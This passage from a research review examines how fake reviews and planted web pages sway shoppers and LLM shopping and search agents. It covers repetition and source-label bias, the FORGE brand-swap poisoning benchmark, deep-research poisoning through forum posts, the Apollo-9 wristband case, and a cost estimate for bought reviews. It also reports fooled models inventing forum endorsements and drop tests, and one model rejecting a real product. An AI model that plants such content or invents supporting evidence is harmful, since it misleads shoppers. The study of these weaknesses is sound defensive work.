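| How often rivals plant complaints | Platform investigations, cost of posting | Complaints about the wrong product or about no product |

Haenni and Hartmann point out that a model of a source represents what someone knows about it, which may differ from how the source really behaves. The 0.3 likewise represents someone's knowledge of the reviews. If Amazon has traced all ten reviews to separate households with no refunds or other connections, it might put the chance of a campaign below 1%. A shopping agent that sees only the page might reasonably estimate 30%. Amazon and the agent should then give the same ten reviews different weights.

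A rough estimate of the chance that one party wrote all ten reviews may be enough. Any chance between 1% and 30% reduces their ratio from 1,024 to between 12 and 1.25. A summariser that can't choose a figure within that range can still treat ten favourable reviews of an unknown seller as much weaker evidence than they look. It can also discount reviews too heavily. If it treats fifty real, separate buyers as one campaign, it loses nearly everything they know. Methods such as peer prediction try to estimate reliability from the way sources agree, but a campaign can produce agreement too.

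Assuming that reviews are independent can reverse a verdict. In the earlier example, 60 reviews called a purifier quiet and 15 called it loud, but the seller had commissioned 45 of the 60. If "good" means quiet, the formula for independent reviews gives odds of about 80 billion to one that the purifier is good. Using only the 30 genuine reviews, it gives odds of 438 to 1 that the purifier is bad, because half of those reviews call it quiet, which is closer to the 40% expected of a bad purifier than to the 80% expected of a good one. Both figures are too extreme, because genuine reviewers also influence one another.

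### How 10,000 shoppers responded

Akesson and colleagues tested how much people discount doubtful praise. In February 2020 they asked a representative sample of 10,000 British adults to choose a product on a site resembling Amazon. Each person picked a category (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners) and saw five products at the same price. The consumer group Which?, which funded the study, had tested all five and rated one a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy". Participants did not see these ratings. To encourage careful choices, the study gave some participants the product they picked.

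The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the site. The first showed genuine ratings and reviews. The second raised the Don't Buy product to 4.8 stars, which also moved it up the search results. The third kept the inflated stars and replaced the product's written reviews with mostly fake praise. In the fourth, the fakes were clumsy: some reviewers admitted that the seller had offered them money, and others reviewed a face cream. The fifth was the third version with a label like "Amazon's Choice" added, and the sixth was the fifth with a warning banner that gave advice on spotting fakes.

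| Version of the site | Chose the Don't Buy product | Chose the Best Buy product |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reviews | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Inflated stars | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Inflated stars and fake text | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Inflated stars and clumsy fake text | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| Inflated stars, fake text and endorsement | 24.8% | 24.7% |
| The same with a warning | 18.9% | 23.9% |

Inflated stars and fake text together more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product. To put a value on the harm, Akesson and colleagues told another 1,000 people the Which? results and asked what they would pay for each product. On average, they would pay about £26 for the headphones that Which? recommended and about £6 for the ones it warned against. On this measure, the fakes in the third version cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent.

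Akesson and colleagues found that clumsy fakes worked nearly as well as careful ones, while Alma Economics found that clumsy fakes put people off. The study designs may explain the difference. Alma left most of the product's genuine reviews in place, while Akesson and colleagues replaced all seven displayed reviews, which removed honest criticism of a bad product as well as adding praise. People who saw the clumsy fakes were also 3.8 percentage points less likely to say they had read the reviews, so some may have relied on the stars.

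An earlier version of the paper has a Bayesian model of why suspicious shoppers still respond. Akesson and colleagues define quality as the share of genuine reviewers who would praise the product, and assume that fake reviews always praise it. If g is the shopper's estimate of the chance that a favourable-looking page offers a genuine review, before reading what that review says, their assumptions imply that one favourable review raises expected quality by

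g × V / (g × M + 1 − g)

where M is the quality the shopper expected beforehand and V is the variance, a measure of how unsure they were. For a purifier that is equally likely to have a quality of 0.8 or 0.4, M is 0.6 and V is 0.04. If g is 0.7, a favourable review raises expected quality from 0.60 to about 0.64. If g is only 0.1, the rise is about 0.004. It never reaches zero, because a fake teaches the shopper nothing and a genuine review teaches them something good.

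The model assumes that fakes are equally likely at every level of quality. For a single review, the conclusion still holds if that assumption is moderately wrong. If plants make up half the reviews of bad products and a fifth of the reviews of good ones, a favourable review is still 1.2 times as likely for a good product as for a bad one. It would count against the product only if plants made up more than 73% of the bad products' reviews. Akesson and colleagues also argue that each further favourable review raises expected quality. That is true if each review has a separate chance of being fake, but if the reviews may come from a campaign, the fourth favourable one can lower expected quality.

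The experiment partly supports the model's prediction that suspicion weakens the effect. Inflated stars and careful fake text raised the Don't Buy product's share by about 10 percentage points among people who said they trusted Amazon reviews, and by about 3 points among those who did not. These figures use a different baseline from the table. But clumsy fakes raised the share by about 7 points in both groups, which the model does not explain. People who distrust reviews may also differ from those who trust them in other ways.

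The warning is better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. It cut the Don't Buy product's share by almost a quarter, but the people it dissuaded mostly moved to middling products rather than the best one. General suspicion made them discount the praise but didn't help them identify which product deserved it. The study did not vary the number of written reviews, so it can't show whether people treated seven favourable reviews as seven separate pieces of evidence or as one.

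## How models respond to source labels and repeated claims

Researchers can test whether repeating a claim makes it more convincing more easily with language models than with shoppers, because they can change one source label or repeat one passage and ask a model the same question again. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their experiments separate the effect of a claim's source from the effect of how often it appears.

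### Which sources models favour

The researchers used 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and products, so that no model could know the answers from its training. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to another plausible value, which gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Each model saw both tables in a pair and answered a multiple-choice question about the detail that differed.

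The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. They measured how far the labels changed the model's answer:

source preference = probability of answer A with labels − probability of answer A without labels

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A's table is attributed to a government agency and B's to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% baseline removes any preference the model already had for the answer itself. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders, because models can favour an answer for its position.

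All 13 models favoured a table with any kind of source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

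A model's stated preference for one source over another does not always match its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' behaviour in 195 cases. The stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour and significantly stronger in 139 cases, and in the opposite direction in 38.

This ranking of sources may be wrong for a given question. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Similarly, a buyer who has slept next to a purifier is a better source on its noise than a government registry. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle conflicting evidence, warns against treating a model's sensitivity to source cues as a measure of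 factual correctness.

Source labels can also be false. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a message's claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing in the conversation verifies that origin. A preference for official sources therefore protects shoppers only if the system that attaches the labels has checked them. If people can label their own web pages as the work of a testing institute, the preference helps them instead.

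### A second source or a second copy

Schuster and colleagues next set one government source against social media, the most and least favoured source types. They strengthened the social media side in three ways. In the first, two users each had a copy of the same table. In the second, one table named both users in its heading. In the third, one user's table appeared twice.

| Social media side | Sources | Copies of the table | Average change in preference |
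|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, separate tables | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users, one shared table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user, table repeated | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

The models responded mainly to the number of copies. When the table appeared twice, all 13 switched to favouring the social media claim, whether the second copy came from another user or the same one. When two users shared one table, the models still favoured the government's claim. A reader who counted sources would respond equally to two users whether they shared a table or had one each, and would ignore a repeat from the same user. The shared table may have had little effect partly because models overlook a second name in a heading, but that can't explain why one user's repeated table had such a large effect.

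This result shows repetition bias with almost everything else held constant. Repeating a table with no source at all also overturned the models' usual preference for a named source. The bias was stronger when neither side had a source, so source labels reduce it somewhat. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A statement seems more accurate to them after a single repetition, sometimes even when it comes from a source they would otherwise distrust.

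The researchers then told the models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, adding: "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This warning moved answers back towards the government source, and it had more effect on mere repetition than on a true majority, as it should. In most cases, though, it did not restore the original order of sources. Fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples) reduced the bias more in the one small model they tried.

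The 30-point figure does not apply directly to reviews. The models had to choose between two answers without reasoning step by step, and the repeated tables were identical word for word. Adding the option "Can't be answered" did not change how 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources, but most models rarely chose it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question. The questions also had factual answers, whereas two buyers can disagree about whether a purifier is quiet without either being wrong. A summariser can report both views, which these models could not do. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

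### Different reports with one origin

Reviews in a campaign usually differ in wording, so a summariser has to recognise more than exact copies. It also has to decide how much a related report should add. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for honest sources that share some of their errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution with equal variance, and each pair of sources has a correlation of ρ, then k sources are worth

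k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten reports are worth ten if ρ is 0, about 1.8 if it is 0.5, and one if it is 1. Counting a group of related reports as one is therefore too harsh unless they add nothing to each other. The formula doesn't cover a paid campaign, whose reports do not depend on the product at all.

In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish five routes to one study from five separate studies. They used a graph, a network of linked records in which a single finding can appear as a result, a table entry and a conclusion. They wrote claims about fictional subjects, used 200 of them for testing, and asked each model how probable each claim was. The two versions with five routes had the same wording and differed only in the sources of the evidence.

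| Model | One study, one route | One study, five routes | Five studies, five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B became almost as confident when one study reached it by five routes as when it was given five separate studies. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, did not respond to either change. The other two responded in the right direction to extra studies and lost a little confidence when the same study was repeated. Qwen3-8B lost confidence even though it reported five sources when there was only one, so a wrong count does not always lead to a wrong judgement.

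Repetition had a different effect when one study supported a claim and another contradicted it. When the supporting study appeared through five routes, GPT-5-mini gave the same verdicts but raised the probability it assigned to the claim by 5.5 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B called the claim supported 69 percentage points more often.

Wang and colleagues also let the models explore the graph themselves, with a limit of six steps. When the supporting study had five routes, all four models used a larger share of their steps on evidence they had already seen, by 6 to 39 points, but two of them became more accurate. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 62 points, and the share of available studies it found fell by 31 points. Because there were only two studies to find, this means it missed one of them in about an additional 62% of its runs, which would account for the whole loss of accuracy. Similarly,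 if a seller repeats a claim on enough pages, a shopping agent with a limited number of page visits may run out of visits before it reaches a complaint.

Telling Qwen3-4B to watch for shared origins did not help. It was right 43% of the time with neither source identifiers nor instructions, and 42% of the time with identifiers and an instruction to count distinct origins.

### Recognising a shared origin without using it

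A stronger model can identify two reports as sharing an origin and still count them separately. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) showed this with medical papers, because one clinical trial often produces several publications. In one case, about the migraine drug erenumab, the model first received the main report of the STRIVE trial. The possible additions were a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

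The researchers gave the model two tasks in separate sessions. In the recognition task, it saw both additions and had to pick the one from an independent study. In the aggregation task, it saw one addition, judged the claim on all the evidence, and stated whether the new report independently corroborated the claim.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed the recognition task in all ten attempts on each of three such cases. In the aggregation task, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts on each case, but it never made this mistake with an exact repeat. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, showed the same gap between the two tasks in some cases. Krishna and colleagues also mention a related test, GroupQA, in which paraphrased repetition could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents did.

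GPT-5.5's mistake is closer to the problem of fake reviews than Schuster's copied tables are, because the papers looked different and shared only their origin. GPT-5.5 may have made the mistake because the aggregation task, unlike the recognition task, didn't tell it what to look for. It may also have taken "independent corroboration" to mean simply another paper that agrees. Either explanation would fit what happened when Krishna and colleagues told it to group the evidence by trial in two further cases. Its errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave credit to the separate trial. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B still made the error every time.

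The study has only 14 sets of medical evidence, and only these five test shared origin by itself. Repeated attempts show that an answer is stable, but they don't add new cases. Trial papers also tend to come with a trial name or registration number, while an outside assistant reading forty reviews from one broker has no similar identifier to group them by.

### Sources with a stated track record

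Other experiments give the model information about a source's reliability. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, science questions along with passages that contained the right answer. Some passages came from a reputable source and others from an anonymous post or a private individual. The models stated higher confidence with the reputable sources but answered more accurately with the others, so their calibration was worse with the reputable sources.

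Kim and colleagues also tested passages in which the right answer came from a guess or a vague memory. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% with no passage to 88% with a guess, while its stated confidence barely changed. They conclude that the models fail to recognize unreliable evidence. They may be right, but every guess in the test was correct, so a model that believed all of them would score well. A fairer test would also include wrong guesses.

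Li, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) by using coin tosses, for which the right response can be calculated. They told models that a source had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time in the past, and that it now reported some probability of heads. Then they showed the models sixteen tosses.

Suppose the source says the coin lands heads 75% of the time, and that a wrong report gives no information about the coin. An ideal reader should then expect heads with probability 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 74%, if the report comes from the better source, and about 64% if it comes from the worse one. If only four of the sixteen tosses then land heads, the chance that even the better source was right falls to about 1%, so the ideal reader disregards the report and expects heads about 28% of the time.

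Of the six models that Li and colleagues tested in most detail, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the less reliable source at the start and dropped its report when the tosses contradicted it. But it still followed the 55% source about 83% as closely as the 95% source, while an ideal reader would follow it 58% as closely. Qwen3-8B dropped the report but hadn't discounted the source, Gemma-3-12B discounted the source but didn't drop the report, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither. The wording of the question also mattered for Llama-3.1-8B, which kept to the source's figure whatever the tosses showed when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, but revised it when asked about the next toss.

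The form of the evidence also affected how much weight models gave it. Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models either a list of 64 tosses or a sentence stating the totals, then measured how many new tosses the models treated the resulting estimate as equal to. The correct number is 64 in both cases. The measured number ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the totals, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned before answering, the number was between 58 and 67 for both forms, because the models wrote down the counts and then added the new tosses to them. If they miscounted, they usually answered from the wrong count.

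Reviews are much messier than coin tosses, but they too can be presented one by one or as a tally. A summariser may weigh the same 64 reviews of a purifier differently depending on which format it receives.

### A speaker's motives

A source's reliability depends on its incentives as well as its past accuracy, since an expert may have a reason to mislead. Researchers use the term vigilance, which *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) explains as using what you know about a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to decide how far to change your mind. People do this to some extent. For example, *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific findings less credible once they learned that the funding was private.

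Models may be too charitable about motives. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models to rate four possible motives of a whistleblower. The models rated self-interest and intent to harm lower than people did, and rated motives such as duty higher. Wu and Shi then used probes, simple statistical tools that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to check whether the models' internal judgements were harsher than their ratings. The internal readings were as low as the ratings for the two bad motives, but lower than the ratings for the two good ones.

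If models treat sellers in the same way, asking a summariser to be frank about a reviewer's motives would not be enough, because there would be no unstated suspicion for it to report. But models may treat sellers differently, since a whistleblower is a more sympathetic figure than a seller promoting a purifier. The study also measured how models rate a person's motives, which may differ from how much they discount that person's claims.

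### Tests on 2026 frontier models

None of these experiments tests a leading 2026 model under Schuster's three conditions. GPT-5.5's trouble with papers from the same trial is the closest evidence that repetition still misleads such models.

Li and colleagues ran part of their coin test on three newer commercial models, which did better than the open-weight models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 66, whether the tosses were presented as a list or as totals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the list a weight of 67 to 72 but the totals only 39 to 49. Claude had an advantage because its reasoning cannot be switched off. All three models gave a source's report no more weight than about two tosses, which is reasonable when the tosses contradict the source. However, Li and colleagues combine the 95% and 55% sources into one figure, so we can't tell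 whether these models distinguish between them.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models, including GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, on claims from a user instead of claims in documents. They chose questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user then argued for a different answer, which was wrong in the first group and correct in the second. A good model should give way only in the second group. The researchers measured this with

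d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often the model gives way to a user who is right, F is how often it gives way to one who is wrong, and z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives way 80% of the time to right users and 25% of the time to wrong ones scores about 1.5. One that gives way equally often to both scores zero.

The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time, regardless of who was right. In nearly every case, a model was most likely to give in at the first challenge, so a user gained little by repeating the claim. The result was different for Schuster's repeated tables, perhaps because it is obvious in a conversation that one person is repeating themselves.

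Basta and colleagues tested references that the models could not look up. The user cited a real textbook when right and an invented one when wrong, without quoting either. Compared with plain disagreement, the citation made five of the seven models more likely to give way, including both GPT-6 models. It also made DeepSeek and the Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. More forceful wording made the GPT-6 models give way less often. A fake review that mentions a laboratory test might therefore influence a model more than one full of exclamation marks, although the study did not test reviews.

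They also told the models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When the user claimed to be an expert, this instruction cut how often Llama gave way from 97% to 11% if the user was wrong, but also from 99% to 38% if the user was right. GPT-6 Luna gave way less often whether the user was right or wrong, and became no better at telling the two apart. The warning banner in Akesson and colleagues' online shop had a similar effect on people.

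## How shopping assistants respond to ratings, reviews and planted pages

A seller who buys reviews raises both the average star rating and the number of reviews. Researchers have measured how much shopping agents rely on each by building mock shops where they can change one without changing anything else.

### A mock shop with random ratings

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES. The agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four, each with a price, a rating and a review count, and is told to choose one for a typical person with no particular requirements. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

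For each kind of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, changed every price, rating and review count by a random amount, and gave some products labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because these changes were random, the products' real quality can't explain the effects of the changes.

Allouah and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice that gives each product a score, U, and turns the scores into probabilities:

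chance of choosing a product = exp(U) / (sum of exp(U) for all eight products)

The score depends on price and reviews as follows:

U = a × rating + b × ln(number of reviews) − c × ln(price) + other terms

The other terms cover position, labels and each product's own appeal. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the review count, going from 50 reviews to 100 has the same effect as going from 5,000 to 10,000. The last two columns of the table show the new chance that the agent chooses a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

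| Model | Rating (a) | Log of review count (b) | With 0.1 more stars | With twice as many reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.9 | 0.42 | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 0.74 | 20.3% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4 | 0.50 | 16.0% | 13.6% |

For all three models, an extra tenth of a star influenced the agents' choices more than doubling the number of reviews did. With that extra tenth, a seller could charge between a quarter and two thirds more without losing any of the agents' purchases. The formula adds the effects of rating and review count separately, so it can't show whether an agent trusts a rating less when only a few reviews support it.

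An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8% or 9%. The models therefore discount labeled advertising slightly, but bought reviews carry no such label.

### Agents compared with people

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models and 30 people the same choices between two similar products. There were 50 pairs of products, and the ratings within each pair differed by at most 10 points out of 100. In some trials, one of the product pages had an added line such as "This product is a best seller!" Each person made 50 choices.

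For 14 of the 17 models, having the higher rating made a product 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Among people the increase was 5 points, which could be due to chance. Two of the other three models chose mostly by the order in which they saw the products. A small lead in rating was usually enough, and a larger one added little. When the ratings were equal, most models chose largely on price.

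Responding strongly to ratings is not necessarily a mistake. If two purifiers differ only in their ratings, 4.5 stars and 4.4, and those ratings are honest, an agent has no reason to choose the lower-rated one. But when agents consistently choose the higher-rated product, a small, dishonest lead becomes much more valuable. A seller who buys enough fake reviews to raise a rating by 0.1 stars might gain a few more human customers and most of the agents' purchases.

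Neither experiment varied whether the ratings were honest, so they don't show whether agents discount suspicious ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Review text can also affect a ranking. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) notes that repeated praise containing no product facts can do this.

### What a bought tenth of a star is worth

The ACES results make it possible to estimate when bought reviews pay for themselves. Suppose the purifier that costs $15 to make and sells for $25 has 77 reviews averaging 4.3 stars. Thirteen bought five-star reviews would cost about $250 and raise the average to 4.4 and the count to 90. They would raise an agent's chance of choosing the purifier from 10% to 16% with Claude Sonnet 4, or to 22% with GPT-4.1.

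At $8 a sale, the seller would recover the cost after about 500 purchases by agents running Claude Sonnet 4, or about 260 by agents running GPT-4.1. This assumes that the shop shows a simple average and deletes none of the reviews. A purifier with 2,075 reviews would need 346 bought reviews to gain the same tenth of a star, so inflating a new product's rating costs much less.

Agents in ACES preferred products with more reviews. This should disadvantage sellers who buy reviews, because their products had far fewer reviews than close competitors in the Amazon study by Gandhi and colleagues. But a rating about 0.11 stars higher would fully offset that disadvantage, and bought reviews inflated ratings by much more than that in the Amazon study.

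### An invented brand in real web pages

Agents that search the web can also find praise for a product on sites other than the shop's. Generative engine optimisation means writing or placing web content so that AI answers mention or favour something. It can be harmless, such as making an accurate article easier to read, but some operators use it to spread invented reviews.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested how models respond to such content with a benchmark called FORGE. They chose 225 products and services in 15 categories, from screen protectors to restaurants in Shenzhen, China. For each, they searched the web in Chinese and saved the first ten usable pages. In the top three, they replaced the main brand with an invented one and left the rest of the text unchanged. They edited only their saved copies, so no shopper saw the invented brands.

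Twelve models then read the ten pages and recommended five options. Luo and Chen counted a model as fooled if its answer included the invented brand. Gemini 3 Flash was fooled least often, at 13.3% of the time, and Ministral 3 most often, at 73.8%. The average was 42.7%. When models were fooled, they put the invented brand first more than half the time. More capable models were not reliably safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled about three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash.

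Luo and Chen also tried altering a single page, using six open-weight models and only digital products. When that page came first, it fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time and the other four between 2% and 11%. When it came lower, it fooled the six models 1% to 4% of the time on average. When all ten pages named the invented brand, the rates ranged from 44% to 100%.

The top-ranked page was also the most likely to be on a forum, blog or other site where anyone can post. This was true of 52% of top-ranked pages across the 225 searches, roughly twice the share at any other rank.

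Even a careful reader could fail this test. Each altered page was a real page with a different brand name, so the main clue was that the brand was unknown. A new, honest brand with three favourable pages would look the same.

### Where models are easiest to fool

The invented brand fooled models 82% of the time for dining, 30% for home appliances and 23% for phones and computers. To explain the difference, Luo and Chen asked the six open-weight models to recommend brands without any web pages. The invented brand succeeded less often in categories where the models' lists overlapped more, with a correlation of −0.65. The models have learned enough about the leading phone makers to detect an unfamiliar brand, but far less about restaurants in Shenzhen.

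An English version with fewer products gave the same order: 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco.

Models seem less likely to be fooled when real brands appear on the same page. In a smaller comparison, adding a paragraph of praise for an invented brand to an otherwise unchanged page fooled models 25% of the time on average, compared with 38% for swapping the brand name and 78% for an article written entirely about the invented brand. The added paragraph also mentioned the brand fewer times, which may explain part of the gap.

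In the two open-weight models that allowed a direct comparison, turning on reasoning raised the fooled rate from 39% to 57% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 72% to 80% for GLM-4.6V-Flash. However, when models mentioned the invented brand and then rejected it, their reasoning was typically about six times as long as when they recommended it. Longer reasoning may help models catch fakes, or models may write more once they have detected a problem.

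Fooled models also invented evidence that was not in the altered pages. Asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the made-up brand Langyu was often recommended in technical communities like V2EX, a Chinese forum, and that drop tests had shown it could survive several falls. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that review sites and user forums often named it as a first choice. Across the models, fooled answers contained between 1.5 and 11 times as many such phrases as answers that left the brand out. A shopper could therefore mistake claims from three planted pages for the opinion of a whole community.

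### Four defences

Luo and Chen tested four ways of protecting the models:

- A sceptical prompt told the model to give less weight to unfamiliar brands unless several independent sources supported them, or to leave them out.
- A prior-knowledge filter kept only brands that the same model had recommended without any web pages.
- An agreement filter kept only brands that appeared on at least four of the ten pages.
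- Re-ranking put news sites and brands' official sites first, shops next, and sites where anyone can post last.

| Defence | Models tested | Effect on the invented brand | Real recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt | 12 | Fooled rate rose from 43% to 53% | Not measured |
| Prior-knowledge filter | 6 | Removed 95% of fakes | 68% |
| Agreement filter | 12 | Removed 90% of fakes | 63% |
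| Re-ranking | 6 | Fooled rate fell from 50% to 42% | None removed |

The sceptical prompt raised the closed models' fooled rate by an average of 24 percentage points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 40% to 84%. The open-weight models' rate fell by about 3 points. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning made models reason about a name they would otherwise have ignored.

Another possible reason is that the invented brand met the prompt's standard. It appeared on three pages that looked independent, while about half of the real brands that models recommended appeared on fewer than three. Following the instruction literally could therefore have favored the fake brand over some real ones.

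The agreement filter worked only because Luo and Chen knew that the brand was on exactly three pages. With a threshold of three, it would have removed almost none of the fakes and still lost 49% of the real recommendations. An operator could have got past the stricter version by placing a fourth page. The prior-knowledge filter is harder to get past, but it excludes every honest brand that is new to the model.

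Re-ranking may work better in practice than it did here. FORGE altered the top three pages regardless of who controlled them, and only about a third of the altered pages were on sites that Luo and Chen classed as open to anyone. Moving news sites to the top therefore sometimes promoted an altered page. A real operator would find it much harder to change a newspaper's article than to post on a forum.

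### Agents that can search again

The models in FORGE had to answer from the ten pages they received, whereas Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, let 13 models decide whether to search again. The researchers asked 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and planted content promoting a particular product or service among the search results. A separate model judged whether each answer recommended that product or service. Across all types of planted content, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

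FORGE had ranked those two models in the opposite order. The table compares the four models in both studies. The FORGE columns are averages for phones, skincare and restaurants, and the last column covers only cases where three planted pages of different kinds agreed.

| Model | FORGE, in Chinese | FORGE, in English | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 60% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 87% | 52% |
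| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56% | 50% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 47% | 0% |

No single test can therefore establish which model is safest. The opportunity to search again and the stricter definition of success may each explain part of the difference. The style of the pages probably mattered too, because Chen and colleagues used newly written content. When FORGE used entirely invented articles instead of swapped names, Claude Sonnet 4.6's fooled rate fell from 47% to 24%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 19% to 56%.

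Chen and colleagues found that planted content succeeded more often when more distinct sources agreed, but that repeating one source made no difference. Ignoring repetition is better than the repetition bias in Schuster's experiments, but it doesn't protect against a campaign that spreads its claim over several sites.

Claude's perfect score may also reflect a tendency to reject too much. In a side test on add-ons for AI agents, Claude rejected OpenClaw, a real system, in eight of ten cases with no planted content. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

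### Cases from the live web

On March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed that planted pages could influence AI recommendations outside a laboratory. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that CCTV journalists invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9, with features including "quantum-entanglement sensors", and used a commercial optimisation service to publish more than a dozen promotional articles. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband. China Media Project (2026) reports that the material included AI-written reviews attributed to fictional customers, and that three days later several platforms were recommending the wristband.

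The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that chatbots still recommended Apollo-9 to some users the day after the broadcast, though most soon began responding that the product was not real. Cheng reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. Alibaba said that the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model was unaffected, which leaves open whether the model had read the planted articles.

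Businesses also pay for this kind of promotion. The Star describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package and then appeared at the top of several assistants' brand recommendations. The service used thousands of accounts to post AI-written articles. Checking that the product exists would not have caught the campaign, because the boilers are real. One market research firm estimated that China's optimisation industry was worth almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, although that total includes legitimate work.

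A television demonstration can show that something happens, but not how often. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a field test in which four AI search tools cited a made-up concept within a week, but most of the researchers' other topics were not picked up. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes an account of a journalist who published a false ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so the chatbots had little to compare the ranking with. FORGE's restaurants were vulnerable for a similar reason.

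Posts on popular forums could reach more people than a new website. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report. In three open-source systems, 17% to 23% of retrieved pages came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, and the same few pages appeared repeatedly for different questions on a topic. One post could therefore influence the answers to many questions.

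The researchers simulated this by adding a short piece of praise for an invented product or service to the search results, without posting anything online. When an agent received the altered result, the invented name appeared in its report 38% to 51% of the time. Agents didn't always retrieve the altered result, so the overall rate was 22% to 37%. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model.

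Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial systems in the same way without misleading real users, so they counted how often those systems cited user-written pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. Blocking all user-written pages barely changed the quality scores of one open-source system, but it removes what real owners report. A filter for unnatural text would have removed genuine posts instead of planted ones, because the planted posts read more smoothly.

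After an early version of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said that people were already using the forum to try to influence AI answers, and they tightened their rules. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. The agent mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

### Newer models

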